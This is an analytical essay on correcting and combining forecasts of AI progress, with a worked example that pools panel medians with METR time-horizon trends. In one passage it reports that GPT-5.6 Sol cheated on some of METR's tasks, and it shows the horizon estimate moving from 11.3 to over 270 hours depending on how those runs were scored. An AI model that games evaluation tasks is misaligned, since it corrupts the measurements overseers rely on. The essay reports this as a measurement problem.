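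Researchers have underestimated AI progress less consistently than *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims. The paper argues that they have done so for more than a decade, leaving institutions to prepare too late. It counts Steinhardt's 2023 round as another underestimate, but both results in that round fell near the middle of his ranges. Raising those forecasts to correct for the large misses of 2022 would have made them worse.

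### Corrections in weather and economics

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts can correct its forecasts well because it has a long record. According to *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), the centre averages 51 versions of each forecast. To correct the average for 10 March, it runs the same model on dates from 4 to 16 March in each of the last 20 years. It subtracts the average of those forecasts from the 10 March average and adds the average of the weather that followed. Nobody can do this with a panel of people, because anyone asked to forecast 2015 now already knows what happened.

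Economists have shorter records and use simpler corrections. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) finds a systematic bias in that bank's forecasts and tries two corrections. One removes the average past error, and the other carries part of the latest error into the next forecast. The second resembles an intercept correction, which adds a recent error to later forecasts. Michael Clements and David Hendry showed in 1996 that intercept corrections can reduce bias after a structural change but may make the errors more variable, according to *postshock* (2026).

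Liu and Vasnev (2026) apply a correction of this kind to pooled forecasts in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, starting with the 1953 airline data that Bates and Granger used in their original study of weights. Averaging two forecasts had reduced the squared error from 188 for the better forecast to 150. Adding half of the previous month's error to each month's average reduces it to 103, a larger improvement than averaging gave.

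A little algebra shows why half worked. Suppose errors have variance σ² and the correlation between one error and the next is ρ. If the forecaster adds a fraction γ of the last error, the expected squared error becomes

σ²(1 − 2γρ + γ²).

This is smallest when γ = ρ and below σ² whenever 0 < γ < 2ρ. Adding half (γ = 0.5) therefore helps if the correlation ρ is above 0.25. The correlation was about 0.54 in the airline data, so the formula predicts a 29% reduction, close to the actual 31%.

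Liu and Vasnev then tested the method on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1969 to 2025 (from 1981 for inflation) and leaving out the pandemic years. The table shows how much the typical error fell with the best fixed fraction, which they could identify only in hindsight.

| Quantity | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | One quarter ahead, using only published outcomes |
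|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Economic growth | 15% | 1% | None |
| Industrial production | 15% | 3% | None |
| Inflation | 3% | 1% | None |

The last column matters most in practice because, when economists forecast the next quarter, the government has not yet published the outcome for the current one. The latest known error is therefore a quarter older, and it is almost no help in correcting the next forecast. Adding half of the last error also made unemployment forecasts 16% worse when the pandemic years were included, because it carried a very large one-off error into later forecasts.

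In the same paper's simulations, when successive errors went from strongly to weakly correlated after 60 periods, adding half of the last error to the next forecast increased the squared error after the change by 11%. Estimating the fraction from past data increased it by 21%, because the estimate still reflected the old pattern. When the correlation rose instead, adding half cut the squared error by 45%.

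Correcting a survey may not make it better than a baseline forecast. In *Predicting Inflation*, Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2010) found that beyond the current quarter, simple "no change" forecasts of US inflation did as well as a survey of professional forecasters, even after they corrected the survey using its recent errors.

Another method needs no past record. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) asks each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. The corrected forecast is three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess. This is meant to correct for the average giving too much weight to evidence everyone shares.

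Suppose everyone has seen a chart that suggests a score of 40, while their private evidence points to 60 on average. If each person gives the two equal weight, the average forecast is 50, however many people take part. Each person expects the others' average forecast to be halfway between 40 and their own forecast, so the average of these guesses is 45. The corrected forecast is 3 × 50 − 2 × 45 = 60, the average of the private evidence.

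A panel forecasting AI progress could try this by adding one question per forecast. It would help when some members have information that their colleagues underrate. It would not have helped much in the summer of 2024, when hardly anyone outside the AI labs had private evidence about reasoning models.

### A test on the 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey shows how a uniform correction would have worked on AI forecasts. The median forecast was for revenue to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but revenue reached $30.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, actual growth (ln(30.4/4.7) = 1.87) was about 1.5 times forecast growth (ln(16/4.7) = 1.23).

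The table uses Epoch AI's reported figures and applies the same factor of 1.5 to every question. It measures growth in log odds for scores capped at 100% and in logarithms for the rest. The second column shows actual growth divided by forecast growth, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Question | Actual growth ÷ forecast growth | Median forecast | Forecast × 1.5 growth | Result |
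|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.5 | $16 billion | $29.5 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cybench | 1.9 | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 1.4 | 60% | 76% | 73% |
| RE-Bench | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 1.0 | 40% | 79% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.7 | 88% | 95% | 81% |
| Public concern | 0.3 | 2% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The revenue row fits because the correction factor was calculated from it. Of the other six forecasts, the correction improves two and worsens four, including RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which were almost exactly right. The corrected FrontierMath forecast depends on the starting point, but measured from 24%, the score after OpenAI announced o3, it would be 49%, which is still worse than the original 40%.

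Even for revenue, 1.5 is probably too large. Part of the miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which the organisers could have fixed by checking it. With that figure corrected, the ratio on a log scale is about 1.3.

Correcting a forecast upward also risks pushing it past the highest score that models can realistically reach. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. A forecast of 95% would have required a single model to solve problems that none of them had solved.

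Revenue also allows a rough test on newer data. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her large miss on 2025 revenue and then forecast that the same three companies would reach $110 billion by December 2026, up from $30.5 billion. Multiplying the growth she forecast by 1.5 on a log scale raises her forecast to about $209 billion. Two of the three companies had already reached $100 billion by July, so her original forecast is almost certainly too low. The corrected forecast will be closer in proportional terms if the December total is above about $152 billion.

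### How much evidence a correction needs

Suppose forecasts have an average error of b, and individual errors vary around it with standard deviation s. Without a correction, the expected squared error is b² + s². Subtracting the average error on n independent past questions replaces b² with s²/n, the variance of that average. The correction therefore helps only if b is larger than s/√n.

In the AI Digest survey, the seven ratios average 1.1, so the estimated bias is 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/√7, or about 0.2, which is about twice the estimated bias. The true threshold is higher because the questions all concern the same year. If the correlation between any two questions is 0.3, the seven provide as much information as about 2.5 independent questions, and the threshold rises to about 0.3.

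The evidence for raising revenue forecasts comes from more than one question, because LEAP and *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. But all of these forecasts cover the same few companies over about two years. Correcting only the revenue forecast is reasonable if the correction is smaller than the past error and the forecasters have not already adjusted for it.

### Forecasters who have already moved

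Forecasters read about their own mistakes, so an analyst who adds a correction may be adjusting for errors they have already fixed. Todd writes that he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. His median for 2026 revenue was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. Multiplying the log growth it implies by 1.5, starting from $30.5 billion, would give about $610 billion, which would require revenue to grow sixfold between July and December.

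In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, closed about half of the gap between the two groups. Most people hardly changed their answers, though 15% of the experts and superforecasters moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

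The panel's forecasts of measurable progress were still behind the trend in spring 2026. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so the horizon would reach it in about August 2027 even if it doubled only every 196 days, METR's slowest estimate for the 50% horizon.

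Individual forecasters have also revised their forecasts and still underestimated progress. A month after forecasting a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours if METR could still measure it. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Three months later they moved their forecasts much earlier, and they now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also changed its date for superhuman AI that month, from 2031 to about 2028.

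A correction that suited the forecasts of early 2025 may therefore be too large for those of late 2026, and nobody can yet measure by how much. The right correction also depends on who is in the pool. Company leaders have been too optimistic, so their forecasts should be shifted toward slower progress. Other forecasters, such as Greenblatt, had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, and raising their forecasts would have made those forecasts less accurate.

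Progress could also slow down. Growth in computing power and research staff may not last, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. Governments or companies could also slow progress on purpose, which the November forecasts assume they will not do. If progress slowed, a correction learned while it was speeding up would push forecasts in the wrong direction, as in Liu and Vasnev's simulations. Because a slowdown is possible but its timing is hard to predict, an analyst who suspects a pool is too low has good reason to raise the upper end of its range by more than its median.

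### Do competition findings carry over to AI?

Doubts about correction also raise the larger question of whether forecasting competitions are a useful guide to AI at all. Competitions score hundreds or thousands of similar forecasts that resolve within days or months, but the most important AI forecasts concern a few events that can each happen only once, possibly many years from now.

The measurements may be inadequate too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records could not support one without strong extra assumptions. A forecast date is meaningful only if the milestone is measurable, the observations are comparable, and the range allows for changes in the test. AI benchmarks often fail the last two conditions, as when METR replaced some of its tasks and Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath. In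 the M competitions, by contrast, the way shops counted their sales did not change partway through.

There is also no evidence that skill at short-range AI forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the AI Digest respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected this later. Epoch AI found that those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If both camps forecast 2025 equally well, we can't tell from their scores which is right about the long run, though the AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest the whole group is right about 2030.

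One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expect human-level AI decades apart, and a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards it. A tournament on benchmark scores would not settle that disagreement.

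Long-range forecasts can also change what they predict, a problem *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for pausing or slowing AI development. If companies followed that advice, the forecast might turn out wrong because people had believed it. A forecast of next month's shop sales rarely changes the sales.

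Defenders of competition evidence can point out that the arithmetic of averaging applies to forecasts of AI in 2040 as much as to forecasts of next week's shop sales. But it guarantees only that the average will be at least as accurate as a typical forecast in the pool, and both could be far from the truth.

Their second reply is that combining forecasts is most useful when conditions change. Wang and colleagues describe structural breaks, sudden and lasting changes in how a series behaves, as a common reason for combining forecasts from models that adapt at different speeds. They also cite Hendry and Clements's argument that the other forecasts in a pool act as a kind of intercept correction to any one of them. If the pool contains both a slow and a fast trend, then whichever proves right, the average will be closer to it than the other trend is.

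The evidence on this reply is mixed. Qian and colleagues simulated a structural break and found that a simple average was less robust than methods that set weights from recent errors only. Using only recent errors makes the weights more relevant but also noisier, and there are few recent errors to use for AI forecasters. The reply holds only if the forecasts in the pool would respond differently to a break. Six trend lines fitted to the same benchmark scores, for example, would all miss it.

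Defenders can also point out that the superforecasters' skill lasted for years, and research cited by Murphy and colleagues confirms this. But the superforecasters showed that skill on short-range geopolitical questions, and they did worse than domain experts at forecasting AI benchmarks.

The last and most practical reply is that people who reject the competition evidence still have to combine forecasts somehow, and relying on one favourite expert or model has even less support, because none has a long-range record on AI either. This is a good reason to keep methods that need no track record, such as equal weights and merging near copies, but not unequal weights, extremizing or a fixed upward shift, which have to be estimated from outcomes that long-range AI forecasts don't have yet.

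## How would one combine forecasts of an AI measure, step by step?

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon of any AI system at the end of the year. On 20 April, when the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. An analyst could have combined these answers with METR's trend into a single forecast in six steps.

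### Step 1: fix the question and the data date

"By the end of 2026" could refer to when a model is released or when METR publishes its reading. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a system, so a model released in late December will have no reading until January. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the three-hour mark to 8 May, when METR published its reading for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while Todd dates it to April, probably because Anthropic announced the model then. METR also skips some releases, and in May it still had no reading for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

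The rules for scoring a run can matter much more. In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

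A workable version of the question is "What is the highest 80% time horizon that METR will have published by 31 December 2026, on the task set it is using at that date, with cheating counted as failure?"

The data date here is 20 April, which leaves 255 days, or 8.4 months, until the end of the year. The panel's survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panellists may have answered after seeing the Mythos Preview result. The institute gives only one median for each group, so an analyst can't separate early answers from late ones, and this example treats the medians as April forecasts.

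### Step 2: compute the trend forecasts

If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every D months, the forecast for the end of the year is 1.5 × 2^(8.4/D) hours. The table applies this formula to the doubling times METR had published by April and to a round figure of four months.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original paper, March 2025 | 3.4 hours |
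| 196 days | Revised estimate, models since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days | Revised estimate, models since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| 4 months | Between METR's two faster estimates | 6.4 hours |
| 89 days | Revised estimate, models since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of three. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported a seven-month doubling time and warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

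All of METR's figures describe the 50% horizon, but the question is about the 80% horizon. METR says the two trends are very similar. An analyst could have checked this against earlier 80% readings. tdo (2025) recorded these as METR published them, in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In August 2025 GPT-5 set a record of 25 minutes, up from 20. Going from 25 to 90 minutes by 20 April 2026 is a 3.6-fold rise in 257 days, or a doubling time of about 139 days, which is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023.

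But METR changed its set of tasks in January, between those two readings, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the change raised its 80% horizon by as much, the like-for-like increase was only 2.3-fold and the doubling time was about 211 days, the same as the original seven months. The 80% record was therefore consistent with either the slow trend or the fast one.

The forecast also depends on the starting date. METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, and the model that held the record on 20 April had been released some time earlier. If it came out two months before that date, the trend would run for 10.4 months instead of 8.4, and the four-month doubling time would give a horizon of 9.1 hours instead of 6.4.

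The experts' median forecast matches the seven-month trend. The panel's forecasts imply doubling times of about 216 days for experts, 209 for superforecasters and 255 for the public, all longer than the longest in METR's revised estimates. Some panellists may have reached the same number by other reasoning, but the experts' median and the seven-month trend are nearly identical, so the analyst should count them once in the pool.

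### Step 3: pool on a log scale

That leaves two different forecasts: 3.4 hours from the experts and 6.4 hours from the four-month trend. With no track record to justify anything else, they get equal weights. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the analyst averages their logarithms, which is the same as taking the geometric mean:

√(3.4 × 6.4) = 4.7 hours.

The ordinary mean would be 4.9 hours, so the averaging rule hardly matters here. The choice of forecasts matters more. Replacing the four-month trend with METR's 131-day figure lowers the result to 4.4 hours, and replacing it with the 89-day figure raises it to 6.1. Counting the three panel medians and both trends as five separate forecasts would give 3.8 hours, because four of the five are roughly the same.

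Doublings of the time horizon are not quite equal steps on METR's tasks, though a log scale treats them as equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming equal steps. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

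Every forecast in this pool is well above 30 minutes, so averaging the logarithms is safe. The trend lines are more of a worry, because the 80% record was still inside the easy stretch in August 2025 and a line fitted to the years before that may have been too steep for 2026. Fithian's paper came out in October, too late for an April forecaster to use, but it applies to the next such forecast.

### Step 4: widen the range

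The three panel medians are within half an hour of one another, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is. METR's own measurements are much less precise. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the reading for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy", and explains that METR can bracket a system's ability only if its tests include tasks the system fails.

METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If errors are roughly normal on a log scale, a typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of about 1.45 in either direction. If the 80% horizon is about as noisy, the slow forecast has an 80% range of 2.1 to 5.5 hours, and the fast one 4.0 to 10.3 hours.

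The slow and fast trends are competing accounts of what will happen, so the analyst should average the probabilities they give to each outcome. The resulting linear pool has an 80% range of 2.5 to 8.8 hours. Its median is still 4.7 hours, because the two forecasts are equally wide on a log scale. The pool gives a 14% chance of a horizon above eight hours by the end of 2026, a level the median LEAP expert expected in 2030.

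This range is about as wide as one from an experienced forecaster. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, a factor of roughly 1.6 each way. The pool's 20th and 80th percentiles are 3.0 and 7.2 hours, a factor of 1.5 each way.

The range could reasonably be even wider. If the analyst adds the 89-day trend as a third scenario with equal weight, the median rises to 6.3 hours and the range becomes 2.8 to 13.6 hours. The top of the range rises by almost five hours and the bottom by less than half an hour.

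Some errors in a measure affect its level much more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in METR's figures for human working time. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

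Such errors usually have little effect on the accuracy of a forecast of METR's published number, because an error that inflates April's baseline also inflates December's figure, unless METR changes its method in between. METR had already replaced its tasks in January and corrected a statistical mistake in March, so another change before December was likely.

### Step 5: decide whether to adjust

On 8 May METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The record would have reached that level in late November on the seven-month trend and in late August on the four-month trend. The result meets the conditions for an adjustment because it was specific and recent, and no trend line fitted in April included it.

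The smallest possible adjustment is to remove values below 3.1 hours and rescale the rest, because the record at the end of the year cannot be lower than that unless METR revises the reading. The April pool gave those values a 21% chance, so removing them raises the median from 4.7 to 5.4 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours now implies growth of only 10% in almost eight months.

The largest adjustment restarts both trends from 3.1 hours on 8 May. With 237 days left, the seven-month trend gives 6.7 hours and the four-month trend 11.9, and their geometric mean is 8.9. This assumes the 3.1-hour reading is accurate. A record is the highest of many noisy readings, so it is more likely too high than too low, and later models may take longer to beat it than the trend suggests.

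The half-and-half rule from the research on managers' adjustments lands in between. Halfway from 4.7 to 8.9 on a log scale is 6.5 hours.

A month later, in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The forecast already assumed the trend, so the analyst should have left it at 6.5 hours.

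### Step 6: score every candidate

The question closes on 31 December 2026, so any score before then is provisional. The Mythos Preview reading is a clear 80% figure, but it dates from May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update. The updated task set contains much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

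A work week means a time horizon of about 40 hours, probably at 50% success, the level METR usually reports first. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's was at least 8 times. Dividing 40 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of 5 to 7 hours. If the May record instead doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 11 hours by 20 November. A provisional outcome of 7 hours is near the middle of these estimates.

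The table shows each candidate's error against both figures in doublings, so −1 means the forecast was half the outcome and +1 means it was twice the outcome.

| Forecast | Hours | Error against 3.1 hours | Error against 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's median | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Experts' median, also the 7-month trend | 3.4 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
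| Three medians and two trends, counted separately | 3.8 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Experts pooled with the 4-month trend | 4.7 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| The same pool without values below 3.1 | 5.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 4-month trend | 6.4 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Pool with half the May adjustment | 6.5 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Pool restarted from the May reading | 8.9 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 89-day trend | 10.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 |

The public's forecast came closest to the May reading and the fastest trend was furthest off, but this comparison is unfair because the forecasts were for December, almost eight months later, so it favours whoever expected the least growth. Compared with 7 hours, the slow forecasts are too low by a full doubling. Pooling the experts' forecast with the four-month trend gave a result that was better than the experts' and worse than the trend's. Applying half the May adjustment removed most of the pool's remaining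 error.

Todd answered the same question as a LEAP panellist and forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. In October he thought this forecast was on track, which fits the provisional outcome. But if the work week in the November reports refers to 80% success, the outcome is near 40 hours and every forecast in the table is far too low. The forecast from the 89-day trend would be low by almost two doublings.

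This example illustrates the procedure, but one question can't show that equal weights or a half adjustment work, because any step that raises a forecast looks good in a year of fast progress. If progress had stalled in May, the same steps would have made the forecast worse than the experts' median. Testing the procedure would take many such questions over several years, with every step written down before the outcomes were known.

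### Signs of a bad pool

Most of the ways to go wrong in this example are easy to spot before the outcome arrives.

- Copies of one source count as several forecasts. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, and Naam notes that several famous forecasts of an AI take-off rely on the same data. A useful test is to ask which forecasts would change if METR found a mistake in its baseline. Those that would all change in the same way belong together.
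- The forecasts measure different things. Pooling Cotra's 24 hours, a forecast of the 50% horizon, with the LEAP experts' 3.4 hours gives 9 hours, which is a forecast of nothing. Even two figures at 80% success may not be comparable. Naam gives 26.7 hours as the horizon that Epoch's Capabilities Index implied for 1 September, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 177 times Google's. Those figures are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes.
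- Some inputs are stale. A forecast made before 8 May and one made after it start from records that differ by a factor of two. Each forecast should carry the date on which its author last looked at the data, and the analyst should update or drop any that predate a large change.
- Someone chose the weights after seeing the answer. It is now easy to argue that the four-month trend deserved all the weight, although in April the 80% readings fitted the seven-month trend about as well. Choosing a doubling time is also a way of choosing weights, because an analyst with five to pick from can get almost any forecast between 3.4 and 10.9 hours. The list of forecasts, the weights, the rule for adjustments and the scoring rule should all be on record before the first outcome is known.
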